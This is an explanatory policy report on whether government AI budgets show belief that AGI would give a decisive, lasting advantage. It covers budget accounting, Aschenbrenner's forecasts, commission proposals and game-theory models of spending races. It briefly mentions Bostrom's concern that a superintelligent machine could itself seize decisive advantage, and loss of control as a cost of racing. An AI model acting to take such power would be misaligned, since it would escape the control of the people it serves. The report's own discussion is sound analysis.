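# Government AI Spending and the Claim That AI Confers Decisive Advantage

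## What is being compared?

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes artificial intelligence (AI) as a race that the United States and its allies must win, and names "global dominance" as the American goal. The administration asked Congress for about $2.8 billion for AI research in fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). The supplement, a yearly account of federal computing research, also lists global dominance in AI among the aims of the funding.

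Commissions, officials and researchers have argued that the first state to build very advanced AI could dominate all others for good. In this report, "the decisive prize" means that lasting dominance. Some have called for a government programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, the American effort that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. A government that believed in the decisive prize ought to have an unusual budget. The US government's $2.8 billion for AI research does not look unusual, although research is only part of what it spends on AI. The question is whether states act as if they believe in the prize. The cases are the United States, China, the Gulf monarchies and the European Union, which is not a state but has a budget and makes law for its members.

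### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A single system would qualify if it could draft a contract, repair software, plan a clinical trial and learn an unfamiliar office job as well as a capable professional. A program that only plays chess would not, even if it beat every human. Definitions vary, and people disagree about how near AGI is partly because they disagree about which tasks count.

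Superintelligence usually means an intellect that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field, but the US government now uses the term more broadly. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they had written AI. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order takes its definition from the existing statute on AI. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, which includes spam filters. When the Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", the projects included an AI tool for reasoning about what lies underground. Spending under that label is therefore not evidence that anyone in government expects a superintelligence.

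A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Current examples are the newest models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The model that ChatGPT launched with in 2022 has long since stopped being one. Compute means the chips and data-centre capacity used to train and run these models. A single training run can occupy many thousands of processors for months. A state trying to reach AGI quickly would want a lot of compute.

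The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The American monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 is a useful test of the idea. The lead was enormous, but the Soviet Union still built its own bomb. Whether the lead was decisive depends on whether the United States could have prevented that, not on whether it chose to try.

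Economists use the term "revealed preference" for inferring what an actor believes or values from what it does rather than what it says. If a man insists that his street is certain to flood but never buys flood insurance, his neighbours have some reason to doubt that he believes it. But he may be unable to afford insurance, insurers may refuse to cover him, or he may expect the council to pay for the damage. The inference is only as strong as the evidence against such alternative explanations, and there are many for what governments do.

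### Three claims about an AI race

Talk of an AI race tends to run together claims that imply quite different budgets.

One claim is that AI matters greatly, as electricity did. A government that believes only this should want its hospitals, factories and offices to use AI well, and need not care much who invented the models. Some of the White House's language fits this view. The official online summary of *America's AI Action Plan* attributes growth, jobs and scientific advances to "the uses of technology", and the full plan identifies the bottleneck as "limited and slow adoption", especially in large, established organisations. The remedies for slow adoption are training, standards and places to test new tools, which are fairly cheap.

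A stronger claim is that being ahead matters greatly. The leader sells more, sets technical standards and fields better weapons for as long as it leads. If it falls behind, it loses these benefits but can try to regain the lead later. The White House made this claim too, when it tied the economic and military benefits of AI to having the largest AI "ecosystem". A government that holds this view should support its industry steadily and perhaps obstruct its rivals. An extra billion dollars buys a somewhat longer lead, which the government has to weigh against whatever else the money could buy.

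The claim that AI confers decisive advantage is that the first state to pass some threshold gains a permanent lead, perhaps because its AI speeds up the building of better AI. Suppose a state is twelve months behind. If AI merely matters, the state gets the benefits a year late. If being ahead matters, it has a year of weaker exports and weapons. If being first confers a permanent lead, the delay may leave it behind permanently, and saving money on AI makes little sense.

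Only the last of these beliefs gives reason to expect a crash programme, with very large sums spent in a few years and a high tolerance for waste. Even then, the programme's size depends on how near a decisive advantage seems and how far spending can improve the odds of gaining it.

Official wording rarely makes clear which claim the speaker holds. President Trump's epigraph to the 2025 plan calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", which sounds permanent. But he states the aim as to "achieve and maintain" that dominance, which implies that it could be lost. The plan's introduction compares the contest to the space race, which the United States won without gaining lasting power over anyone. In a June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the president credited the American lead to the AI industry's talent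 and to light regulation. There he was claiming that the United States is ahead, and the lead he described is held by companies.

The same blurring occurs outside government. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, predicted "generational technological leadership" for the nation that "effectively harnesses" the next forms of AI (SCSP 2024). A lead that lasts a generation is long but not permanent, and a country can harness a technology effectively without being the first to build it.

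### The kinds of state money

Governments pay for AI in several ways, and a dollar of one is not equivalent to a dollar of another.

Research grants pay universities, laboratories and firms to find things out, with no expectation of repayment. Several American agencies, for example, jointly fund the National AI Research Institutes, which study AI and its uses. In procurement, by contrast, the state is a customer. An army that buys access to a commercial model gets a service, while the seller keeps the technology and can sell it to others. Large procurement sums show that a government finds AI useful, which is compatible with all three claims.

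When a government buys equity in a company, it becomes a part-owner. In China, state-backed investment funds called government guidance funds buy stakes in firms and seek outside capital alongside public money. Gulf governments, such as those of Abu Dhabi, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, invest through state-owned sovereign wealth funds. A stake may keep its value or grow, so a billion dollars of shares can end up costing the public nothing. A stake is also weaker evidence than a grant of the same size that a government believes AI confers decisive advantage, because a fund may buy into an AI company just to make money.

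Subsidies lower a firm's costs through cash, tax relief, or cheap electricity and computing time. SCSP reported in 2024 that the Chinese government was subsidising computing power. Loans fall between a subsidy and an investment. If the borrower repays, the state gives up only the difference between its interest rate and the market rate, though it bears the risk of default until then. Adding loans to grants at full value therefore overstates what taxpayers have paid.

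Announced totals need the most caution. Suppose a government commits $2 billion, hopes that companies will put in $18 billion, and announces a $20 billion AI initiative. Officials often call such a total "mobilised investment". Most of the private money would be capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Some of it may never arrive, and companies might have spent some of it anyway. Announcements also tend to combine several years of spending into one figure, which makes it look large beside any annual budget.

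### From request to payment

Public money also passes through stages, and the amount can change at each. Suppose a government plans a $10 billion national computing centre for AI.

| Stage | What happens | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Budget request | The government asks the legislature for the full price | $10 billion |
| Enacted budget | The legislature passes a law granting part of it | $6 billion |
| Contract ceiling | The agency signs a building contract that would cost this much if it took up every option | $9 billion |
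| Obligation | The agency legally commits itself to pay $3 billion for the first phase of the contract and $1 billion in research grants | $4 billion |
| Spending | By the end of the year the treasury has paid the bills for finished work | $1.5 billion |

Newspapers could report five different figures for this programme and all be correct. The ceiling can exceed the enacted budget because it includes options for later phases, which the agency has not committed to and would need more money from the legislature to take up. The obligation is therefore stronger evidence of belief than the ceiling. The request is also useful because it shows what the executive wanted before the legislature acted.

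In the United States, Congress can also authorise a programme at one level in one law and then provide less in another. SCSP found that many science agencies had received less than the amounts authorised by the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law on semiconductors and research. Yearly appropriations provide only discretionary funding. Mandatory funding comes through other laws, including one-off reconciliation bills, which can pass the Senate by simple majority, so a total based only on yearly appropriations will leave it out.

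Comparing figures from different budget stages can reverse the apparent trend. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research across agencies, lists $118.5 million in actual funding for the National AI Research Institutes in fiscal 2023, $69 million enacted for 2024 and $72.3 million requested for 2025. The 2025 request is 39 per cent below the 2023 actual figure but about 5 per cent above the 2024 enacted figure. The National Science and Technology Council warns that actual spending in high-priority fields tends to exceed requests, because agencies receive and fund more proposals than they had planned for. Comparing this year's request with last year's actual spending therefore tends to exaggerate a cut.

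### Why no government publishes a complete figure

When SCSP tried to trace five years of federal money for AI research, it complained that the government had no standardised, timely and accurate reporting. Late budgets made the money harder to trace, because Congress often funds agencies through continuing resolutions. These stopgap laws largely carry on the previous year's funding levels and obscure what individual programmes receive. Better bookkeeping would help, but it would not remove the deeper obstacles, which any government would face.

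Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle to measuring government AI spending. The United States publishes overall totals for intelligence spending but classifies most of the detail. In the federal research account, the National Science and Technology Council names the National Security Agency and the intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, as participants, but neither has its own budget line. The council doesn't explain why, and outsiders cannot work out how much these agencies spend on AI.

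Equipment is also hard to classify, because the same government supercomputer may simulate the climate one week and train an AI model the next. The Department of Energy's fiscal 2026 request sought $744.7 million for large computing systems and the software that runs on them, and attributed $75.4 million of that to AI. Counting the whole sum as AI infrastructure would add almost $670 million to the federal AI total with no increase in actual spending. Either count is defensible, since a machine bought for physics is also AI capacity if the government decides to use it that way.

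Some AI spending is also part of programmes with other purposes. Of the $2.8 billion in the 2026 request, only about $1.8 billion is for work mainly about AI. Agencies arrived at the other $1 billion by estimating how much of their spending on robotics, data analysis, cybersecurity and other fields supports AI. The coverage of defence spending changes too. NITRD describes its earlier published series as nondefence spending, though its list of agencies includes some defence offices, while the 2026 figure includes roughly $640 million from the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense.

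More than half of that $1 billion comes from the National Institutes of Health, the federal medical research agency, whose entries show how rough the method can be. The agency counted 40.3 per cent of its large-scale data research as AI in fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026, even though the programme shrank from $1.33 billion in 2024 to $802 million in the 2026 request. It also counted 24.3 per cent of its computing infrastructure as AI in all three years. Such constant ratios suggest that the agency applied a fixed percentage to each programme, because the share based on a count of actual projects would have varied at least slightly from year to year, especially in a field changing this fast.

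## Who says AI offers a decisive prize, and what did they ask governments to spend?

The idea of a decisive prize comes from philosophy. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom asked whether the first project to build a machine far more intelligent than people could take control of the world. He thought the answer depended mainly on how quickly the machine improved. If it went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or weeks, rival projects would be unlikely to make the same jump at the same time. If the change took decades, several projects could advance side by side and keep each other in check.

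The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that what counts as such an advantage depends on the holder's situation. A technology that would have let its holder conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. A lead in AI would have to be decisive against states that already have nuclear weapons.

Bostrom worried a good deal that the machine itself would take that advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner turned the argument into advice for the United States. He had worked at OpenAI on controlling AI smarter than people, and in June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay that forecast AGI as soon as 2027. He opened the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* by claiming that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". He also expected the US government to have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028,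 because he thought no start-up could handle superintelligence. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, noted that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis.

### How a small lead could become a permanent one

Aschenbrenner's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. AGI arrives, meaning AI that can do complex knowledge work at least as well as people. That work includes AI research.
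2. Developers put many copies of it to work on building better AI. The outline *Summary of Situational Awareness* gives his estimate that vastly superhuman systems would follow about a year after AGI.
3. Because progress is now so fast, a lead of a few months amounts to a very large difference in ability.
4. The leader's AI speeds up the rest of science and industry, and the leader gets weapons and wealth that nobody else can match.
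5. The leader uses that power to stop anyone from catching up.

To illustrate the third step, suppose two countries are on the same path, one six months behind the other. If AI ability doubles once a year, the leader's AI is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If automated research cuts the doubling time to one month, the same six months contain six doublings, and the leader's AI is 64 times as capable. But the follower is still only six months behind, and unless something stops it, it will have the leader's present abilities by then. The gap becomes permanent only if the leader is able and willing to use it in the meantime to keep the follower from catching up.

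The fourth step is harder to check. According to AI Law Wiki's summary of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence could compress a century of discoveries into a decade, and that a lead of "even months" could be overwhelming. His example of a decisive gap was the 1991 Gulf War, where he put the coalition's technological lead over Iraq at 20 to 30 years. These figures are hard to reconcile. At ten times the normal pace of discovery, a six-month lead equals only about five years of ordinary progress, and the leader would need to be two or three years ahead to match the Gulf War gap. A lead of months would be enough only if discovery went much faster than that, or if it produced a particular military capability that rivals could not counter, such as a reliable way to find submarines carrying nuclear missiles.

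Software is also easier to steal than military aircraft. Aschenbrenner recognized this and wanted much tighter security at American laboratories, because a rival could erase the lead at once by copying an AGI's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model.

### The 2024 call for a Manhattan Project

Five months after the essay came out, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners approved. Congress set up the commission in 2000 to report on the security effects of trade with China.

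The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" and added in the same sentence that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". Cate Burgan, who covered the report for the trade publication MeriTalk, quoted "usurp" instead of "surpass", so the wording seems to have changed around publication. More importantly, the definition contains two thresholds. A system as good as people in every domain is AGI in the usual sense, while one that beats the best person at everything is closer to superintelligence. A programme could reach the first threshold and still be years from the second, and Congress would not know whether the programme it funded had succeeded.

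The commission asked Congress to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", with funding, to pay leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. A company is more likely to build a very large data centre for the government if the government can promise to buy from it for several years. The commission also asked Congress to direct the secretary of defense to give items in the AI supply chain a "DX rating", the highest priority under the rules for defence orders.

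In *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, the policy analyst Dean Ball wrote that the rating would put the government first in line for every AI chip Nvidia sold, for the chips already in American data centres, and for electrical transformers or anything else the project needed. The government could not seize private property, but Ball thought the arrangement came close to a command economy for AI.

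The commission did not say how much its proposal would cost. According to a news report reposted as *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, it stressed public-private partnerships but offered no specific investment strategies. Ball read the proposal as an open-ended commitment and estimated that it could conceivably run to hundreds of billions of dollars over a few years.

The commission's recommendation gave "U.S. AGI leadership" as the goal and did not say that the winner would dominate for good. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. His claim is about a large advantage, and many such shifts in history later reversed.

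### What happened to the recommendation

By November 2025 the commission's published priorities no longer included the AGI programme. Nine of the ten key recommendations in the *2025 Report to Congress* are public, and the programme is not among them. The tenth, on technology competition with China, is in a classified annex and may include some form of the proposal.

The commission then turned to quantum technology, asking for a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030. It called for "significant funding" but again named no sum. Its reasons, which mention AI only in a parenthesis, come closer to claiming a decisive prize than anything in the 2024 recommendation. It wrote that whoever leads in quantum technology "(and artificial intelligence)" will gain an "asymmetric and likely persistent advantage in intelligence and targeting". It warned that being first in quantum could have "irreversible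 strategic consequences", partly because a quantum computer might break the codes that protect most digital communication.

The commission published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* on 18 November 2026, with a chapter on China's attempt to control AI technology from chips to finished models. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) highlights mostly defensive recommendations. The commission wanted Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to undergo security assessments before they go into critical infrastructure. It also wanted companies exporting advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales would not use up manufacturing capacity the United States needs. Radio Free Asia mentions no AGI programme among the 30 recommendations.

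Congress has not created the programme either. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, it told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI. A committee can prepare for a crash programme, but it costs very little and does not commit Congress to anything.

There is still time for Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government project to come true. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach found his predictions more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Commercial deals and looser export controls did not fit the response Aschenbrenner had expected from a government alarmed about its security.

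### Moonshots at an affordable cost

In January 2025, as Donald Trump returned to office, SCSP sent him a memo titled *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*. SCSP complained that China had at least two national programmes openly aiming at AGI while the United States had none by that name. It wrote that the Biden administration had favoured "pilot programs" and that the most ambitious American effort might be a $2 billion research campaign that the Pentagon's research agency had announced in 2018.

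SCSP wanted several "moonshot" programmes at once, each modelled on efforts like the Manhattan Project. A general supervised by the president's AI adviser would run an AGI computing cluster on a military base near Washington, where the project could get permits quickly and use military engineers. A steering committee would work for six months, following the example of the National Defense Research Committee of 1940, whose scientists drove early work on radar and the atomic bomb. SCSP also asked the National Security Council for options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that an enemy had turned into weapons.

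SCSP's memo closed by promising "dominance for the next century", yet it emphasized thrift. It described its proposals as "cost-effective" and its funding strategies as "conservative", but gave no overall price. For long-term construction, it proposed a national infrastructure bank that would draw in private capital with cheap loans, loan guarantees and equity investments. SCSP's reason for thrift was that AGI is "not a pure hardware game", so the country could afford several attempts. That may be right, but it is hard to see why affordability should matter so much if a century of dominance is at stake.

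The memo also calls AGI the next "general purpose technology", like electrification and digitisation. The United States led in both, but other countries could still use them. SCSP drew its conclusion about a century of dominance from this comparison without explaining why AGI would be different.

### The requests that had a price

The best-known figure predates *Situational Awareness* and comes from the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Congress created the temporary commission in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. The report proposed that the government double non-defence spending on AI research every year, from $2 billion in fiscal 2022 to $32 billion in fiscal 2026. That would have totalled $62 billion over five years, with more than half spent in the last year.

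In May 2024 a bipartisan Senate working group led by the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, endorsed the figure. It wanted annual spending on non-defence AI "innovation", a looser term than research, to reach at least $32 billion as soon as possible. The endorsement set a goal for the appropriations committees but provided no money.

The target year has now passed. Excluding the Department of War's share, the administration requested about $2.2 billion for AI research in fiscal 2026, roughly 7 per cent of the target. Agencies count AI research too roughly for the exact percentage to be reliable, but no plausible recount would close the gap.

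The commission wanted the full $32 billion for broad research, including more institutes and shared computing for universities. Its case for the money did not depend on a race to a single threshold that would give the winner a decisive advantage. SCSP grew out of that commission, and Schmidt chaired both, but SCSP's AGI memo does not include the figure.

### Permanent dominance or just leadership?

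The table sets out what each of these bodies and authors said about the lead and how much public money they asked for.

| Who and when | How they described the lead | How long it would last | Public money sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on AI, 2021 | Leadership in AI | Not stated | $32 billion a year by fiscal 2026 |
| Senate working group, May 2024 | Leadership in AI | Not stated | At least $32 billion a year |
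| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | "Decisive economic and military advantage" | Permanently, if the winner chooses | No public budget |
| USCC, November 2024 | "U.S. AGI leadership" | Not stated | A crash programme with no price |
| SCSP, January 2025 | "Dominance" | "The next century" | Several crash programmes with no overall price |
| White House, July 2025 | "Unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance | Until someone else takes it | No overall price |
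| USCC, November 2025 | "Asymmetric" advantage in intelligence and targeting | "Likely persistent" | Unpriced funding, for quantum |

The two requests that name a sum rest on the weaker claim, that the United States should lead. The people who came closest to promising lasting dominance didn't name one. Perhaps nobody knew what AGI would cost, which was a fair excuse in 2024. But leaving out the sum also let them avoid saying what the government should give up to pay for it.

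Official language has not become more precise since. The White House's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 treats dominance as something to maintain, and the September 2026 order extended the term "Super Intelligence" to ordinary software. The commission's tone has softened. When it published a glossary of AI terms in 2026, its chair, Randall Schriver, said that the competition with China "carries real stakes for our security and our economy", as USCC reported. Most people would agree with that, including those who don't believe AI offers a decisive prize.

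### Is China racing for it?

The journalist Garrison Lovely found no evidence in the commission's nearly 800-page 2024 report that China was trying to build AGI. The report's few mentions of AGI were all in the passages recommending that the United States build it. Yet Helberg had told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Lovely compared this to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States, although it had four and the United States had dozens.

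The scarcity of public evidence for a Chinese programme doesn't disprove the commission's claim, because a secret or very new programme would leave little trace in public documents. But the evidence would be just as scarce if there were no programme. SCSP's evidence is more concrete, since the two Chinese programmes in its memo are institutes in Beijing that openly pursue AGI, but their aim doesn't show that China has a national crash effort. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, concluded in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that AGI was moving up Beijing's list of priorities but was not the "North Star" that it is in Silicon Valley, at least not yet.

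Another answer is that the United States should want to build AGI first whatever China intends, and even if no other country is trying, if the first country to build it wins for good. But without a close rival, the United States could take longer and spend less each year. The case for a crash programme depends on an opponent who might build AGI soon, and the commission gave no evidence of one. A crash programme might also create that opponent, since China's leaders would have good reason to respond to it.

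### Is AGI anything like a bomb?

Ball doubted the comparison with the Manhattan Project. He pointed out that armies depend on electricity and computers, but nobody thinks of their most fearsome weapons as "electrical" or "computerized", and a Manhattan Project for electricity sounds strange. The atomic bomb was a single device with an obvious moment of success, whereas AGI may turn out to be a general tool that gradually improves logistics, design and communications.

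Aschenbrenner's supporters can accept most of this. They argue that AGI would be decisive because it would invent the weapons, even if it were not itself a weapon. They can also point to the scale of construction. Ball acknowledged that something like the Manhattan Project might be appropriate if AGI required data centres costing $100 billion or even $1 trillion. In November 2024 he doubted that such data centres would be necessary, but Dubach's retrospective favours Aschenbrenner on that question.

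Ball's practical questions have held up better. He asked who would run the project, whether the government would merge the leading companies, whether their many foreign employees could take part, and whether the armed forces would release AGI to the public. The commission answered none of these questions. Ball found no mention of AGI outside the recommendation, even though the report has a detailed chapter on competition with China over AI. He guessed that some of the report's authors had inserted the idea to test the reaction to it. He later helped draft the *AI Action Plan*, which does not include a Manhattan Project for AGI.

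He also questioned whether the United States would win a race between governments. He quoted the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who thought China could build a gigawatt data centre in about six months and fill it with chips, though it had not yet tried. Two years later, the commission's 2026 report found that China's gap in computing power was "substantial, largely due to U.S. export controls on advanced chips", according to Stan (2026), in *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips*. The gap makes an American win more likely but weakens the case for hurrying.

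### Does any threshold confer lasting power?

The CNAS researchers asked what would follow if AGI came, leaving aside whether it will. They argued that building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". A country with AGI would still need to find valuable tasks that it could do more cheaply than the alternatives, then turn the results into wealth and military power. They thought this conversion might not work at all in some cases. They also warned that AGI might not arrive suddenly or visibly, in which case there would be no clear moment when anyone had won.

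In *Two Loops* (2026), the commission's own staff described this slower kind of contest, writing that competition over AI would shape the balance of power "for decades". They worried that cheap, open Chinese models would spread through factories, logistics and robotics, and that China's AI and its manufacturing would strengthen each other. The United States could then lose ground even if it had the best model in the world. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* also describes Chinese developers competing along other lines of progress, partly because they face constraints that American companies do not.

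In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, argued that AI could give someone a decisive strategic advantage even in a slow takeoff, where progress speeds up gradually. If each year brings ten years' worth of normal progress, a country two years ahead is twenty years ahead by today's standards. The argument depends on the leader keeping its discoveries to itself for those two years, and it fails if new inventions still have to wait for factories, tests and trained soldiers.

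The CNAS researchers advised Washington to run an exercise on when it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China got there first. The exercise makes sense only if coming second could be very harmful, though the preparations assume that the loser could still catch up.

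## How much would a state that believed this spend?

The people who promised lasting dominance did not say how much it would be worth paying to get it. Simple models can give a rough answer, as can the costs of the Manhattan Project and of Apollo, the programme that put Americans on the Moon.

### A threshold for belief

Suppose a government is deciding whether to spend an extra sum, S, on reaching AGI first. On average, the spending pays if

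q × d × V > S

Here q is the probability the government gives to the decisive prize being real, d is how much the money would raise the country's chance of winning it, and V is the value of winning.

Any figure for V is a guess. A convenient one is $31 trillion, roughly what the American economy produces in a year. Ignoring growth, a government that discounts the future at 5 per cent a year would place the same value on a permanent annual gain of 5 per cent of national output. Permanent dominance over every rival might well be worth more.

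Suppose that $100 billion would raise the chance of winning by five percentage points, say from 50 to 55 per cent. If the prize certainly exists, the expected value of that increase is 5 per cent of $31 trillion, or $1.55 trillion. The government breaks even when q, the probability that the prize exists, is about 6.5 per cent, so it could be very sceptical about decisive advantage and still have good reason to spend the money. If it accepts the other figures and still refuses, it must think q is lower than 6.5 per cent.

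The threshold moves a great deal with the other two numbers, however. The table shows the credence at which $100 billion breaks even.

| Gain in the chance of winning | Winning is worth $31 trillion | Winning is worth $310 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 65% | 6.5% |
| 5 points | 6.5% | 0.65% |
| 20 points | 1.6% | 0.16% |

A budget therefore puts a limit only on the product of q, d and V, so a minister who approves spending may believe in the prize less than one who rejects it. A minister who is certain of the prize, but thinks $100 billion would improve the odds by only 0.3 percentage points, should reject the spending, because its expected value is $93 billion. A colleague who gives the prize a 2 per cent chance, but thinks the money would add 20 percentage points, should approve it, because its expected value is $124 billion.

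### When a rival is spending too

How much a country's spending improves its odds depends on what its rival spends. Economists call a situation like this, in which each side pays whether or not it wins, a contest. In the simplest version, each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, so a country that spends $300 billion against a rival's $100 billion has a 75% chance of winning. Corchón's survey of the field, *The theory of contests*, notes that economists have derived rules of this kind from models of patent races and innovation tournaments. Economists also study lobbying and lawsuits as contests, but patent races and innovation tournaments are more like a race for AGI.

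Call the country's spending x and its rival's y. On average the country gets qV × x/(x + y), minus the x it has spent. The first billions improve its odds a lot and later ones less, so it should stop when another dollar adds only a dollar of expected value. Ghosh and Goldberg (2023), in *Best-Response Dynamics in Lottery Contests*, give the formula for that point, which in these terms is

x = √(qVy) − y

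If the rival spends more than qV, the best reply is to spend nothing, because competing for the prize is no longer worth the cost. If two equal rivals each choose their best reply to the other, each spends qV/4.

For example, suppose qV is $2,400 billion, the value of a $31 trillion prize at a credence of just under 8 per cent. Equal rivals then spend $600 billion each. Each has an even chance of winning, worth $1,200 billion, and so comes out $600 billion ahead. If they had agreed to spend $60 billion each, the odds would have been the same and each would have come out $1,140 billion ahead, because most of the spending in a close race only offsets the other side's spending.

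A state whose rival spends nothing can win the contest with a token sum, however much the prize is worth, so it matters whether China is racing.

The share rule is one case of a more general rule that Corchón describes, in which a number between zero and one measures how sensitive the odds are to spending. Equal rivals spend in proportion to that number. At one half, the $600 billion becomes $300 billion. At zero, the outcome is all luck and nobody should spend anything. At the other extreme, in the military game Colonel Blotto, whoever commits more to a battlefield always takes it. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) contrasts that rule with the share rule, which it recommends for market competition and other cases where partial rewards make sense. A decisive prize has no partial rewards, so the shares here have to stand for the odds of winning all of it. That is reasonable if luck matters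 in research. If the bigger spender always won, a country slightly behind would have to overtake its rival or give up.

### What if companies are already paying?

Neither the atomic bomb nor the Moon landing had a commercial industry racing towards it. AGI does. Let K be what a country's own companies spend on the race, and suppose that a private dollar does exactly as much for the country's chances as a public one. The state then needs to supply only what is missing. Its best top-up is

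√(qVy) − y − K

or zero if that is negative, where y is now everything the rival country spends, public and private.

Take two countries whose governments both put qV at $2,400 billion and have not yet spent anything. One country's companies spend $600 billion, and the other's spend $100 billion.

| In billions of dollars | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Own companies' spending (K) | 600 | 100 |
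| Rival's total (y) | 100 | 600 |
| Best total for the country | 390 | 600 |
| State's best top-up | 0 | 500 |

The leader's companies already spend more than the national interest requires, so its government should add nothing. The laggard's government should add $500 billion, to bring the country's total to $600 billion. The leader's best total is then $600 billion, which its companies already cover, so its government should still add nothing. The two governments' spending therefore differs by $500 billion even though they hold the same belief.

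A laggard's budget is therefore the better test of belief. In this model, a state should start to add money once qV exceeds (K + y)²/y. For the leader, that threshold is $4.9 trillion, so if the prize is worth $31 trillion, its government can put the probability of the prize at almost 16 per cent and still sensibly spend nothing. The laggard's government should start spending once it puts the probability above 2.6 per cent.

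The test works best on a laggard that is still within reach of the leader. As the leader's total rises beyond $600 billion, the laggard's best reply shrinks, reaching zero at $2,400 billion. A government that has given up may therefore believe in the prize as firmly as one that is racing for it. A single year's budget also may not be the government's best reply. Ghosh and Goldberg show that when two rivals take turns adjusting their spending, it settles very quickly if they are equal but may never settle if they are unequal.

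### Where the assumptions fail

The least realistic assumption is that private money is a perfect substitute for public money. Companies build data centres mainly to serve paying customers, and they may put some of them abroad or sell their best models to a rival's allies. They have little commercial reason to pay for the strict security that would keep a foreign state from copying a model. If only a third of the leader's $600 billion helps the country to win, K is $200 billion and the government should add $190 billion. Spending nothing would then reveal something about the leader's beliefs. But public money can also displace private money. If a government pays for a data centre that a company would have built anyway, $1 billion of subsidy adds less than $1 billion to the national total.

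V is also a single sum for the whole future, while governments budget by the year. If the five-point gain requires $100 billion a year for five years, the break-even credence rises from 6.5 to about 32 per cent. The totals in the contest also have to cover the same period for both countries. A data centre whose chips will be out of date in a few years should not count towards them indefinitely.

Both formulas also leave out the possibility that hurrying causes a disaster. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the $31 trillion prize is real, and expects its spending to raise its chance of winning the prize by five percentage points. The expected gain is $310 billion. If the haste also adds one percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe that would cost the country $31 trillion, the expected loss is $310 billion too. The gain and loss cancel out, so the government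 has no reason to spend anything, even though it takes the prize seriously.

### When winning first is dangerous

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) studied this trade-off for RAND, an American research organisation, in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They define AGI as AI that can replace human thinking on most or all tasks that matter to the economy or the military, and assume it is a sharp break from existing AI. In their model, two countries choose at the same time whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to speed up and take less care. Exactly one country gets there first and receives a payoff of A, while the other receives a smaller payoff, B, from using the technology later. If either country speeds up, both suffer damage of c, which represents misuse, loss of control or a war between great powers.

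Suppose A is 100 and B is 20. If both countries move at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first and an expected value of 60. A country that speeds up alone raises its chance to, say, 70 per cent and its expected value to 76 before damage. If the damage is 10, it is left with 66, which is still more than 60. Its rival has the same reason to speed up, so both do. Their chances are then even again, and the damage reduces each country's expected value to 50. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both do worse than if they had held back.

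If the damage is 20, speeding up alone yields only 56, and neither country has reason to break ranks while both go at a normal pace. But a country that expects its rival to speed up should still do the same, because the damage will happen anyway and it would otherwise get 24 instead of 40. The researchers call this a coordination game, and its outcome depends on trust. In general, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when

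(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

where x is the chance that a country at normal pace comes first against one that has sped up, 30 per cent in this example. When c is larger than the left-hand side, restraint can last.

A government can therefore be sure that the first country to build AGI will gain enormously and still refuse to race, if it fears the damage more and can check that its rival is holding back. Checking this is hard, and Abraham and colleagues stress the need for ways to do it. Part of the pressure to race also comes from their assumption that one hasty country causes all the damage. They acknowledge that two hasty countries might make a catastrophe more likely than one would, in which case holding back could make sense even if the rival raced.

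In this model, states choose how to balance speed and care rather than how much to spend. A state can speed up by moving resources away from reducing risks, so it could race hard without increasing its AI budget.

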